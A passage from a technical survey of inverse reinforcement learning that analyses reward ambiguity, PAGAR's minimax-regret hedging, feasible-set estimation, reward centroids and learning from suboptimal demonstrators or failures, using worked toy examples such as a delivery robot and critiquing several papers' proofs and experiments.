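If the gate was open in nine of the ten recordings, no reward scores above zero. If it was open in all ten, the highest score is 0.2, for a reward of 1 when the gate is open and −1 when it is shut. If it was open in only eight, the highest score is again 0.2, but for the reward with those signs reversed, which implies that she rides to the canal hoping to find the gate shut. The gate will be shut at least twice in about 26 percent of samples of ten.

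Every positive score here measures the difference between what happened to the cyclist and what she could expect. More recordings make that difference smaller, but a finite sample rarely matches the true odds exactly, so the top-scoring reward usually fits chance outcomes in the recordings. Limiting what the reward can depend on helps a little. If the reward can't distinguish a shut gate from a deliberate ride on the road, then with eight open gates a constant reward scores best, which is degenerate but at least not the reverse of the truth.

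Zhou and Li make the related claim that learning from a few trajectories can cause a large loss under the true reward with high probability. Their proposition gives only an upper limit on the loss, which can't show that losses are large. The proof also assumes that the average distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities is zero, because the estimates are right on average. But distances are never negative, so they don't cancel as errors do. After one ride, for example, the observer estimates the chance of an open gate as either 100 percent or 0. The first estimate is off by 0.1 and occurs nine times in ten, and the second is off by 0.9 and occurs once in ten, so the average distance is 0.18.

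### Two places to visit

Zhou and Li's 2023 paper gives the clearest example of a best-scoring reward that fails. An agent starts in state s0 and must reach states s2 and s6 within five steps, each with a probability of at least 0.5.

Only the choice at s0 matters, because everywhere else the two actions have the same effect. Action a1 leads to s6 without passing through s2. Action a2 leads to s2, where chance takes over: the agent moves on to s6 with probability 1/5, stays in s2 with probability 1/5, and otherwise misses s6. After a2, the chance of reaching s6 in time is therefore

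1/5 + (1/5)² + (1/5)³ = 31/125 = 0.248

Let p be the probability of choosing a2. Then

chance of reaching s2 = p

chance of reaching s6 = (1 − p) + 0.248p = 1 − 0.752p

Both are at least 0.5 when p lies between 1/2 and 125/188, or about 0.665. (The paper's main text gives the upper limit as 125/178, about 0.702, but this is a slip. At that value the agent reaches s6 only 47 percent of the time. The appendix has the correct fraction.)

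The candidate rewards give ω points for being in s2 and 1 − ω for being in s6, with ω between 0 and 1. Maximum entropy IRL selects ω = 1 on Zhou and Li's demonstrations, which gives no points for being in s6. The optimal policy for this reward always takes a2, reaches s6 only 24.8 percent of the time, and fails the task.

It is tempting to conclude that IRL picked the wrong reward from a class that contained a right one, but the class contains no right one. Whatever the reward,

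return = p × (return after a2) + (1 − p) × (return after a1)

which is a straight line in p. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, unless it is flat. At p = 0 the agent never reaches s2, and at p = 1 it rarely reaches s6, so both ends are unacceptable. Under every reward, then, some unacceptable policy does at least as well as every acceptable one. No reward in the class is task-aligned, by the definition of 2023 or that of 2024. Adding other rewards on states and actions wouldn't help, because their returns would be straight lines too. The task asks for two probabilities that are both high enough, and maximizing an expected total can't express that.

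So no selection rule could have made a learner that optimizes a single reward succeed in this example. Older methods that don't require a single optimal policy would do better. Feature matching looks for a policy that visits s2 and s6 as often as the demonstrator does, and only a policy with the demonstrator's p does that. If the demonstrator is acceptable and the recordings are representative, the result is acceptable too. Maximum entropy IRL would also reproduce the demonstrator's p if its weights could take any size, but in the example they must add up to 1. With ω = 1 and about 1.25 expected visits to s2, even the model's own randomized policy takes a2 about 78 percent of the time, which is too often.

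### Keeping many rewards and limiting the worst regret

Zhou and Li's remedy is Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, or PAGAR. It keeps every reward that scores at least δ, a threshold that the designer sets somewhere below the best score. For each of these rewards, a policy's regret is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own:

regret(π, r) = max over all policies π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

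PAGAR searches for the policy whose largest regret over all the kept rewards is smallest. It treats this minimax problem as a game with three learners and updates all three in every round.

1. The antagonist, a second policy, trains on the current reward. Its return serves as an estimate of the best possible one.
2. The protagonist, the policy that the designer will eventually use, trains on the same reward, with its own experience and the antagonist's.
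3. The reward search changes the reward so as to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. A penalty discourages rewards that score below δ.

The idea comes from work by Dennis and colleagues (2020), in which a similar search chooses difficult training environments instead of rewards.

Measuring regret instead of return has some advantages. The zero reward, which causes problems for other selection rules, does no harm in the set because every policy has zero regret under it. Adding a constant to every policy's return under some reward also changes nothing, since the constant cancels in the subtraction. But the size of a reward does matter. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every regret under it by ten, so that reward has more influence on the policy.

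Hedging succeeds in the two-state example because the worst regret over several rewards can be lowest at an intermediate p. Regret under any one reward is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at an end, but the worst regret follows whichever line is highest at each p. We can find its minimum by ignoring the slight discounting and counting s6 once, when the agent arrives. Action a2 then gains 1.25 points over a1 at ω = 1 and loses 0.752 points at ω = 0. If the set includes both extremes, the worst regret is the larger of 1.25 × (1 − p) and 0.752 × p. It is lowest where the two are equal, at p = 0.62, and the agent passes there.

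The table shows the policy that minimizes the worst regret for several ranges of ω.

| Rewards in the set | p | Chance of reaching s2 | Chance of reaching s6 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | fails |
| ω from 0.4 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | fails |
| ω from 0.2 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.41 | fails |
| ω from 0.05 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | succeeds |
| ω from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | succeeds |
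| ω from 0 to 1, with double points for s6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | fails |

Making the set slightly larger is not enough, because every reward with ω above 0.38 favors a2, and hedging among rewards that all favor a2 does not change the policy. The policy becomes acceptable only when the set extends down to about ω = 0.06, where it includes almost the whole class. Zhou and Li report a best score of about 2.8 and say that any threshold below 1.1 works (1.2 in the appendix).

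At that point the demonstrations have ruled out almost none of the candidates, so the designer's choice of the two features determines the result. As the last row shows, if s6 earned twice as many points, the same procedure would choose p = 0.45 and visit s2 too rarely. The procedure succeeds only if the points for s6 are between 0.84 and 1.66 times those in the example. The margin rule was similarly sensitive to the units of the features.

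The delivery robot in the new building shows what happens when the demonstrations come from elsewhere. PAGAR trains where the learner is, so the score compares route A, from the first building, with routes D and E:

J = (d + 4b) − the larger of 6b and d + b

With weights of length at most 1, the best score is 0.59, at d = 5b. The score is positive because no mixture of D and E has A's features. D and E tie under the best-scoring reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

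With the threshold lowered to zero, the set contains all weights with b ≥ 0 and d ≥ 2b, including the true reward (d = 1, b = 0). Within this set, D can beat E by as much as 1.34, and E can beat D by as much as 1. A robot that takes E with probability p has a worst-case regret of 1.34p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and this is smallest at p = 0.43. The robot therefore delivers 43 percent of the parcels, almost the same as the 42 percent from the closest feature match. PAGAR can't distinguish the true reward from the misaligned ones in the set, so it balances them according to the robot's possible regret under each.

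### When hedging is certain to work

Zhou and Li prove that this balancing produces an acceptable policy under certain conditions. Their simplest theorem assumes a finite list of policies. Suppose ten of them are acceptable and the set of rewards contains at least one task-aligned reward. Then a policy π* is acceptable if, under each reward in the set, fewer than ten policies do at least as well as π*. If π* were unacceptable, all ten acceptable policies would beat it under the task-aligned reward, contradicting the assumption that fewer than ten do at least as well.

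Such a policy exists if the set is narrow enough that, under each reward kept in it, fewer than ten policies do at least as well as the demonstrator's (counting the demonstrator's own). The demonstrator's policy then qualifies, so copying the demonstrator is one safe way to satisfy the theorem in the demonstrator's environment.

A second theorem, for PAGAR itself, compares ranges of return. For each task-aligned reward, it identifies a top range in which a high return reliably means a high rank in the task. Between the bottom of this range and the worst acceptable policy lies a buffer of returns. The theorem has three conditions:

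1. The set contains a task-aligned reward.
2. The widest top range of any task-aligned reward in the set is narrower than the narrowest buffer.
3. Some available policy resembles the demonstrations so closely that it lands in the top range of every task-aligned reward and has less regret than the narrowest buffer under every misaligned one.

A policy that fails the task can't have the smallest worst-case regret. It lies below the buffer of a task-aligned reward, so its regret under that reward is at least the buffer's width. The policy in the third condition has a smaller regret than that under every reward in the set. With a stricter version of the third condition, the chosen policy also falls in the top range of every task-aligned reward.

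None of this applies to the two-state example, because no reward there is task-aligned and the first condition fails. PAGAR still succeeds, for the geometric reason above. The example shows that hedging can work in a case the theorems don't cover, but it provides no evidence about the cases they do cover.

The second condition is hard to meet because the score doesn't fix a reward's scale. Multiplying a task-aligned reward by 0.001 doesn't change how it ranks policies, so it is still task-aligned, but its buffer becomes a thousand times narrower. Its score is also multiplied by 0.001. If the recordings average out to an available policy, all scores are zero or negative, so the smaller reward scores at least as well as the original and stays in the set. Shrinking it further makes the narrowest buffer as small as we like, so the condition fails. The theorem can therefore help only if the designer's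 class of rewards excludes such copies, or if luck or a change of environment has raised the threshold above zero.

Zhou and Li expect the second condition to hold more easily in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, because aligned and misaligned rewards should differ more clearly there. They also consider it reasonable to assume that the demonstrator has low regret under all the kept rewards. This is reasonable in the demonstrator's own environment, where a threshold of δ on the score directly limits the demonstrator's regret, but it may not be in a new environment. Under the weights in the delivery robot's set, the regret can reach 1.34 for taking E and 1 for taking D.

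The designer has to choose the threshold. If it is too tight, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and if it is too loose, no policy can do well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a tight threshold and adjusting it according to the results. This is sensible, but the designer then has to check whether the trained policy does the task, and that check adds information that the demonstrations didn't contain. Zhou and Li also prove that if the best-scoring reward is task-aligned and IRL would have worked, PAGAR finds an acceptable policy too, as long as the threshold is not too far below the best score.

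### Mazes with one demonstration or ten

The main tests use MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated mazes. In one task the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In another it must find the opening in a wall and reach a target on the other side. The positions of the objects, walls and doors vary randomly between episodes. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, but according to Zhou and Li's conference slides, the human expert who gave the demonstrations could see the whole maze.

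Zhou and Li added PAGAR to two existing methods and compared each combination with the original. The methods were generative adversarial imitation learning and VAIL, a variant that limits how much information the discriminator can use. They scored every policy by the maze's built-in reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the target.

With ten demonstrations, the versions with PAGAR needed less practice than the originals to reach high scores. With a single demonstration, PAGAR with VAIL again learned much faster than VAIL alone. A further test on the key-and-door maze compared two forms of the discriminator's output, each of which allows a different class of rewards. PAGAR needed fewer samples than plain adversarial imitation with either form.

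In the test closest to misalignment, the ten demonstrations came from the maze with a single wall, but the agents learned in mazes with more walls and in one with four rooms. PAGAR outperformed adversarial imitation, VAIL and IQ-Learn, which learns action values without a separate reward network. Zhou and Li call this setting zero-shot because there were no demonstrations from the new mazes. But every agent practiced in the new maze while its reward was still changing, so the test doesn't show that a finished reward from one maze would work in another. The experiment with the disabled-leg ant had tested that kind of transfer for adversarial IRL.

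### Running robots and recorded data

On simulated robots that run, hop or swim, PAGAR mostly reached the same performance as the original methods in fewer rounds. On half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, it needed half as many rounds as adversarial imitation or VAIL. Comparing rounds favors PAGAR, though, because it trains two policies in each one. If both collect a full batch of experience, PAGAR used about as much experience on half-cheetah as the other two methods.

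In the list of settings for PAGAR combined with adversarial imitation and with VAIL, only half-cheetah with VAIL has a threshold below the best score. All the other runs kept only the best-scoring reward. PAGAR with adversarial imitation therefore learned half-cheetah in half the rounds without a wider set of candidates, so something else must have helped, perhaps the second policy or the additional experience.

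The 2024 paper adds tests in which the learner can't practice and learns instead from a recorded mix of expert demonstrations and random behavior. Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with RECOIL, an existing method for this setting, and averaged the results of four runs per task.

| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
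| Walker | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The largest gain, 12 points on half-cheetah, is smaller than the spread of the original method's runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, three runs at about 91 and one at about 50 would produce both the average and the spread. PAGAR may have prevented an occasional bad run without improving the typical one by much. The walker score didn't change, and the gains on hopper and ant are modest.

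These runs also don't follow the theory closely. RECOIL doesn't learn a reward directly, so Zhou and Li rebuilt it around one. They replaced the threshold and the regret with what they call a heuristic loss, which has a fixed weight of 0.001. As printed, half of this loss is always zero, because it takes the smaller of zero and a ratio of two probabilities, which can't be negative. That may be a misprint. Either way, the results provide little evidence about minimizing the worst regret over a set of rewards.

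### Misaligned rewards or slow learners

Zhou and Li conclude that PAGAR mitigates reward misalignment, but their tests support only the narrower conclusion that it often imitates better or faster when demonstrations are scarce or come from a different maze. An agent trained by plain adversarial imitation can do badly in a maze even if its reward doesn't rank a failing policy above a successful one. For example, the discriminator may distinguish the agent from the demonstrator so easily that nothing the agent tries earns much reward, the agent may explore too little to find the key, or it may be unable to copy a demonstrator who could see the whole maze.

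Learning speed is weak evidence for the same reason. A misaligned reward should limit how well a policy can do, however long it trains. In several of the robot tests, both methods reached about the same final performance, which suggests that the original methods' rewards were good enough there.

Zhou and Li could easily have checked for misalignment directly in a maze by freezing the reward that the original method learned and comparing its returns for policies that reach the target with its returns for policies that don't. The definition of a task-aligned reward calls for this comparison, but neither paper reports it. A second useful control would keep the antagonist and its extra experience but train on the best-scoring reward alone. Because the maze runs used a threshold below the best score, the difference between that control and full PAGAR would measure how much the wider set of rewards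 contributes.

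## Using the whole set of fitting rewards, or data on failures (2021–2026)

PAGAR guards against a wrong choice of reward by training against many candidates at once. Since 2021, other researchers have postponed the choice and tried to estimate the feasible set. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) treats every IRL algorithm as a function that picks one reward from this set, and studies the set rather than how an algorithm picks from it.

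### Estimating the feasible set

For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, every fitting reward has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and the V terms are potential shaping. A is a penalty that is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others. The demonstrations put no upper limit on these penalties, whereas the action probabilities of an entropy-regularized demonstrator would fix them.

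An observer usually has to estimate both the policy and the transition probabilities, and errors in either distort the set. Metelli and colleagues prove that the distortion stays in proportion to the errors. Suppose an observer believes that the cyclist's gate is open eight times in ten, when it is really open nine. If her reward is 1 on the towpath and 0 on the road, V is 9.1 on the towpath and 8.1 on the road, so the estimated set contains a reward within 0.9 × 0.1 × (9.1 − 8.1) = 0.09 of hers. The theorem doesn't identify that reward.

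To guarantee that a reward will work in a second environment, they assume that every reward that fits in the first environment also fits what the demonstrator would do in the second. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting. It rules out cases like the delivery robot's, where "reward blue tiles" fits in the first building but not in the new one.

Their experiment probably violates the assumption too. In a 3×3 grid, an obstacle in the central square blocked the agent on 80 percent of its attempts to pass. The learner then had to act in grids where the obstacle blocked it 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time. Copying the demonstrator worked worse the more the new grid differed from the original, while a reward chosen by a margin rule led to an optimal policy. A reward that heavily penalizes the central square would also explain why the demonstrator went around it, but an agent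 following that reward would still avoid the square when the way was clear. The margin rule succeeded because it didn't pick such a reward. In 200 random problems, margin, feature-matching and maximum entropy rules all needed fewer samples than a random pick from the estimated set, so a good selection rule is still needed after the set has been estimated.

These results also assume that the observer can test any action in any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops this assumption, so the learner has to travel to a state before it can learn anything there. In their example, a person prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that hasn't explored the paths can't tell this person from one who prefers the carrot.

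Their algorithm explores wherever better knowledge would most reduce its uncertainty about policies that might be optimal. It stops when every reward that truly fits has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and every reward in that set is close to one that truly fits. In a test with four paths, the algorithm needed 10,780 samples, compared with 17,840 for random exploration and 24,180 for a simpler version that went wherever its uncertainty was greatest. A learner that could query any state needed only 1,900. The target was modest, since a policy passed once it had closed 60 percent of the gap between the worst possible return and the best.

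Later work questions whether it makes sense to estimate the set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that the set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output it, and calls it a "mere theoretical tool". The paper grades each reward by how badly it fits, whereas the older approach treats all rewards outside the set as equally wrong. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers recordings that miss at least one state at every time step. The rewards that are then certain to fit are "almost-constant" and therefore useless for planning. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that the set can shrink to the zero reward alone if rewards must be weighted sums of known features.

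### Best case, worst case or average

Collecting better data can narrow the set of fitting rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses, within a fixed budget, the environments in which to watch the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a designer who can't collect more data but still has to act in a new environment. They sort existing methods into three groups.

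- Best-case methods pick any fitting reward and plan with it, which works if the pick happens to be right.
- Worst-case methods, such as PAGAR, minimize the largest regret over the set.
- Average-case methods, such as Bayesian IRL, weight the fitting rewards and minimize the average regret.

Lazzati and Metelli find the best-case approach too optimistic. The worst-case approach can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also needs a limit on reward size, because the set is unbounded and the worst regret would otherwise be infinite. The usual limit keeps every reward between −1 and 1, and they note that nobody knows what bias this introduces.

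Averaging also needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggested treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can favor some policies over others before the observer has seen any behavior, though the proof doesn't show how large the bias usually is. The delivery example shows a similar effect in its feature weights. If d and b are each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, route A is best under 47 percent of the weights, B under 25 percent and C under 28 percent. An observer who chose this prior to be neutral would therefore start out thinking A almost twice as likely as B to be the best route.

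Their replacement prior limits the demonstrator's returns and the penalties for other actions, instead of the rewards. With these limits, every policy's set of fitting rewards has the same volume in the demonstrator's environment, but the volumes can differ in a new one. Lazzati and Metelli present the prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real rewards follow it.

### The average reward is a copy of the policy

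As in Bayesian IRL, minimizing the average regret means planning with the average reward, or centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive this average exactly for the new prior, up to shifting and rescaling, instead of approximating it by sampling.

| Assumed demonstrator | Average reward for action a in a visited state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy-regularized | log π(a given s) |
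| Noisily optimal | log π(a given s), minus the same logarithm for the likeliest action |

For an optimal demonstrator, their algorithm gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. An observer can calculate all this from recordings, without knowing any transition probabilities. Suppose an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states, each in at least a tenth of the recordings, and each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states. By their formula, 60 recordings are then enough to find the average reward exactly with 95 percent probability.

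The drawback of this simplicity is that the entry for an entropy-regularized demonstrator is the log-policy reward, which kept the walker turning left at the fallen tree. Her liking for the lake appears in V, but the new prior treats positive and negative values of V alike, so they cancel in the average. The entry for an optimal demonstrator likewise only rewards repeating the demonstrator's actions.

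The simulations confirm this. On a 10×10 grid, the demonstrator moves right for a few squares and then stops. In the new grid the arrow actions are reversed, so choosing "right" moves the agent left. A planner with the average reward tended to replay the demonstrated actions, much like a policy that Lazzati and Metelli had built to match the demonstrator's action frequencies as closely as possible. If the demonstrator had been heading for something on the right, "right" now leads away from it. The average reward does favor going to the correct place in one way, because stopping where the demonstrator stopped earns a point at every step. Lazzati and Metelli did not score these policies against a true reward, so we can't tell from the simulations whether replaying the actions served the demonstrator's purpose.

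### Averaging and hedging in the new building

For the delivery robot, suppose the designers are sure that neither deliveries nor tiles are bad, and let the weights d and b each range from 0 to 1. All these weights fit the demonstrator's choice of A, so the demonstration rules none of them out.

The average weights are d = 0.5 and b = 0.5. With these weights, route D scores 3 and route E scores 1, so the robot takes D and loses the parcel. D also wins under 90 percent of the individual weights.

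Minimax regret does slightly better. The regret from taking D is at most 1, when only delivery matters (d = 1, b = 0), and the regret from taking E is at most 5, when only tiles matter (d = 0, b = 1). If the robot takes D with probability p, its worst regret is the larger of p and 5 × (1 − p). This is smallest at p = 5/6, so the robot delivers one parcel in six.

Suppose the designers now divide the tile count by 6, so that D has features (0, 1) and E has features (1, 1/6). The weights again range from 0 to 1.

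| Unit for tiles | Average return of D | Average return of E | Choice by average | Probability of D under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tiles | 3 | 1 | D | 5/6, or 0.83 |
| Groups of six | 0.5 | 0.58 | E | 5/11, or 0.45 |

With the new unit, averaging picks the correct route and hedging delivers more than half the parcels, so both methods depend on the unit, as the margin rule did. The change lowered the largest possible weight of a single tile from 1 to 1/6. A range of 0 to 1 therefore contains a judgment about how much a tile could matter compared with a delivery, even though it looks neutral.

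Lazzati and Metelli's own average avoids the question of units because it doesn't use features. But the demonstrator never faced a choice between D and E, so both get the same reward and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

### A worse policy to beat

The original margin rule compares the demonstrator with every alternative, including good ones. Several later methods keep the margin but measure it against behavior already known to be worse.

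An early version appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). Castro says a conference rejected the paper in 2011 and he later posted it almost unchanged. The paper proves that an expert's behavior can fail to reveal large differences between bad policies. Suppose an expert always takes the best of three actions, and one of the others is harmless and one is disastrous. A reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for both the harmless and the disastrous one explains the expert's behavior perfectly.

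Castro and colleagues collect demonstrators of different skill and sort them into ranks. They then find the reward weights that maximize the gaps between neighboring ranks. Each gap is measured from the best-scoring member of the lower rank to the worst-scoring member of the higher one, with some slack for mistakes in the ranking. They tested the method on a 16×16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones. The optimal policy didn't reveal this, but the ranking did, because they had designed the lower-ranked policies to differ in which rows they followed. With four ranks of demonstrators, the learned reward was higher for even rows, and the resulting policy did at least 20 percent better than the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

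A single bad policy is easier to obtain than a full ranking. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, first estimate the feasible set from recordings. They allow some slack for sampling error and for a demonstrator who is only nearly optimal. To avoid degenerate rewards, they then solve

maximize r · (d_E − d_sub) over all rewards r in the estimated set

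Here d_E lists how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and d_sub lists the same for a policy known to be suboptimal. The suggested choice for that policy is one that acts at random, which is almost never optimal. The zero reward gives a gap of zero between the two policies, so any reward that ranks the demonstrator above the suboptimal policy scores higher.

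The tests used random problems with 10 states and two actions, whose rewards were 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. The demonstrator took the better action only 52 percent of the time. A third of the program's trajectories came from the random policy. Across 200 runs for each amount of data, the program generally came closer to the optimal behavior than a maximum likelihood method did. Reducing the slack and adding human comparisons of trajectories each improved the results.

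The test suits the program well. The demonstrator takes the better action slightly more often than the random policy does, so maximizing the gap pushes the reward in the correct direction in every state. But the test also comes close to meeting the likelihood method's assumptions, since a noisily optimal demonstrator with α = 1 would also take the better action about 52 percent of the time. The likelihood method got no separate sample of bad behavior, which may explain part of the difference.

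### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the approach to several demonstrators who all make mistakes. The designer states for each demonstrator k the largest possible shortfall from the optimum, ε_k. A reward fits if no demonstrator's regret under it exceeds the stated limit:

regret of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k, for every k

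Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of fitting rewards can only shrink or stay the same. If the designer's limits on how far each demonstrator is from optimal are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Demonstrators who are all far from optimal can still identify good rewards if they have different strengths, because a reward that badly misjudges the optimal policy must then make at least one of them look worse than the designer's limit allows.

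Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward from the set that maximizes the gap between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline. For language models, they suggest using the original pretrained model as the baseline.

Their main test is a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator uses only the one portal it knows. In the other, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth is optimal. The table gives the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

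| Demonstrators | Method | Regret with 1 demonstrator | Regret with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy fails in the first version because it treats frequent behavior as good. At every portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past, so the method learns that walking past is better. A constant reward would score zero on this measure, the best possible score, because every policy is optimal under it, but maximizing the gap to the baseline normally excludes constant rewards.

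The second test would reveal a constant reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote dummy calls for the rest. The researchers then measured how often the learned model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would do this half the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent, so it usually favored the nearly correct answer. The new method averaged 70 percent, rising from 64 percent with one demonstrator to 75 percent with five.

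These results depend on the stated limits. In the grid, the researchers set ε to 0.1 for every demonstrator. When the right limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learned reward's performance on validation data. As with PAGAR's threshold, this check requires outside information about the task.

### Failures of the reward model

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, use the word "failure" differently. They try to reconstruct the reward a language model learned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that stands for human preferences. They say that earlier attempts, including those by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Sun and van der Schaar in 2025, gave equal weight to every pair of outputs and left the reward as ambiguous as in classical IRL.

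Patel and colleagues first trained several small models to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward so that they knew the true reward. For each prompt, they paired an output from the original model with one from the detoxified model and treated the latter as preferred. This gave 20,000 pairs per model family.

A failure is a pair or output that the learned reward handles badly, and the method finds failures in two ways. Without labels, it flags every pair in which the preferred output's lead is below a threshold, which includes near ties as well as reversed rankings. With labels, it also flags outputs whose reward has the wrong sign, such as a toxic text with a positive reward. The reward has two parts. One part learns from all pairs, and the other adds corrections for failures. Training minimizes

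loss on all pairs + λ × stricter loss on failures + (λ/2) × squared size of the corrections

In the margin version, the loss is the amount by which the preferred output's lead falls short of a required margin, which is larger for failures. The maximum entropy version instead makes the preferred output probable, and requires more decisive probabilities for failures. The weight λ starts high and declines during training so that the model doesn't fit noise.

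Two kinds of score for Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, give conflicting results. F1 measures how well the learned reward classifies outputs (higher is better). The last column shows a version of the STARC distance between the learned reward and the classifier's reward (lower is better).

| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
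| Margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the version without labels is the farthest from the true reward, although their text says it came closest. That version reproduces the underlying scores worst, even though it is the best classifier. Only the versions with labels came closer to the true reward than standard IRL did.

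The delivery example suggests why. Suppose A is the preferred output and B is the other one. They tie under the true reward, but a method without labels treats the tie as a failure and requires A to score higher, which is possible only if the reward puts weight on tiles. A label marking B as acceptable would show that the tie is not a mistake.

The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that stricter constraints on failures leave fewer fitting rewards, which is true of any extra constraint. Patel and colleagues infer from this that the distance to the true reward can't increase. But the constraints may exclude the true reward, and the distance does increase in the table when the method has no labels.

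The learned rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues used them to detoxify a model with 360 million parameters, about 6 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with about 9 percent when they used standard IRL's reward and 4 percent when they used the original classifier. On 10,000 human-labeled comments, the failure-aware reward was right and standard IRL wrong on 1,001, while the reverse was true on 457. But when few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one, the failure-aware method did no better than standard IRL and sometimes slightly worse.

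### What one known failure adds

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot learn of a failed trip in the first building. Route C′ crossed four blue tiles, like A, but didn't deliver the parcel, so its features are (0, 4). A has a reward d higher than C′, whatever the weight on tiles.

With B, C and C′ as competitors, the margin is the smaller of 4b and d. For weights of length at most 1, it is largest when d = 4b, which gives d = 0.97 and b = 0.24. Delivery now has most of the weight, but the robot avoids D only if d is more than five times b, so it still takes D. If the designers also know that B is acceptable and remove it from the competitors, only the gaps d + 4b and d remain, and the rule picks the true reward.

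| Routes that A must beat | d | b | Return of D | Return of E | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | D |
| C | 0.24 | 0.97 | 5.82 | 1.21 | D |
| B, C and C′ | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.46 | 1.21 | D |
| C and C′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | E |

The choices in the last two rows don't depend on the unit used for tiles. As long as B is a competitor, the balance is four tiles per delivery in any unit.

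C′ is an unusually helpful failure because it crosses exactly as many tiles as A. If the failed trip had crossed only two tiles, the rule would give d = 0.45 and b = 0.89 even without B, and the robot would take D. A random policy is also a poor comparison because it crosses fewer tiles than A. A robot that took A, B and C equally often would average 0.67 deliveries and 1.33 tiles per trip. The demonstrator's reward would exceed that robot's average by d/3 + 8b/3, which gives b eight times the weight of d.

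The designers don't need data on a failure as convenient as C′ if they use B as a good example. Castro and colleagues' ranking method would put A and B in the upper rank and C in the lower one. The gap between the ranks is then the smaller of d + 4b and d, which is again largest at d = 1 and b = 0.

The same knowledge also helps the rules that use the whole set. With d and b between 0 and 1, learning that A beats C′ changes nothing, because it only requires d ≥ 0. But if every successful route must score at least as high as every failed one, B must score at least as high as C′, so d ≥ 4b. The remaining weights average d = 0.67 and b = 0.08, which give E a score of 0.75 and D a score of 0.5. Under minimax regret, the probability of choosing D falls from 5/6 to 1/5. Averaging, minimax regret and margin maximization, which all lose parcels when the designers know only what the demonstrator did,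 therefore all favor the delivery once the designers also know which alternatives are failures.
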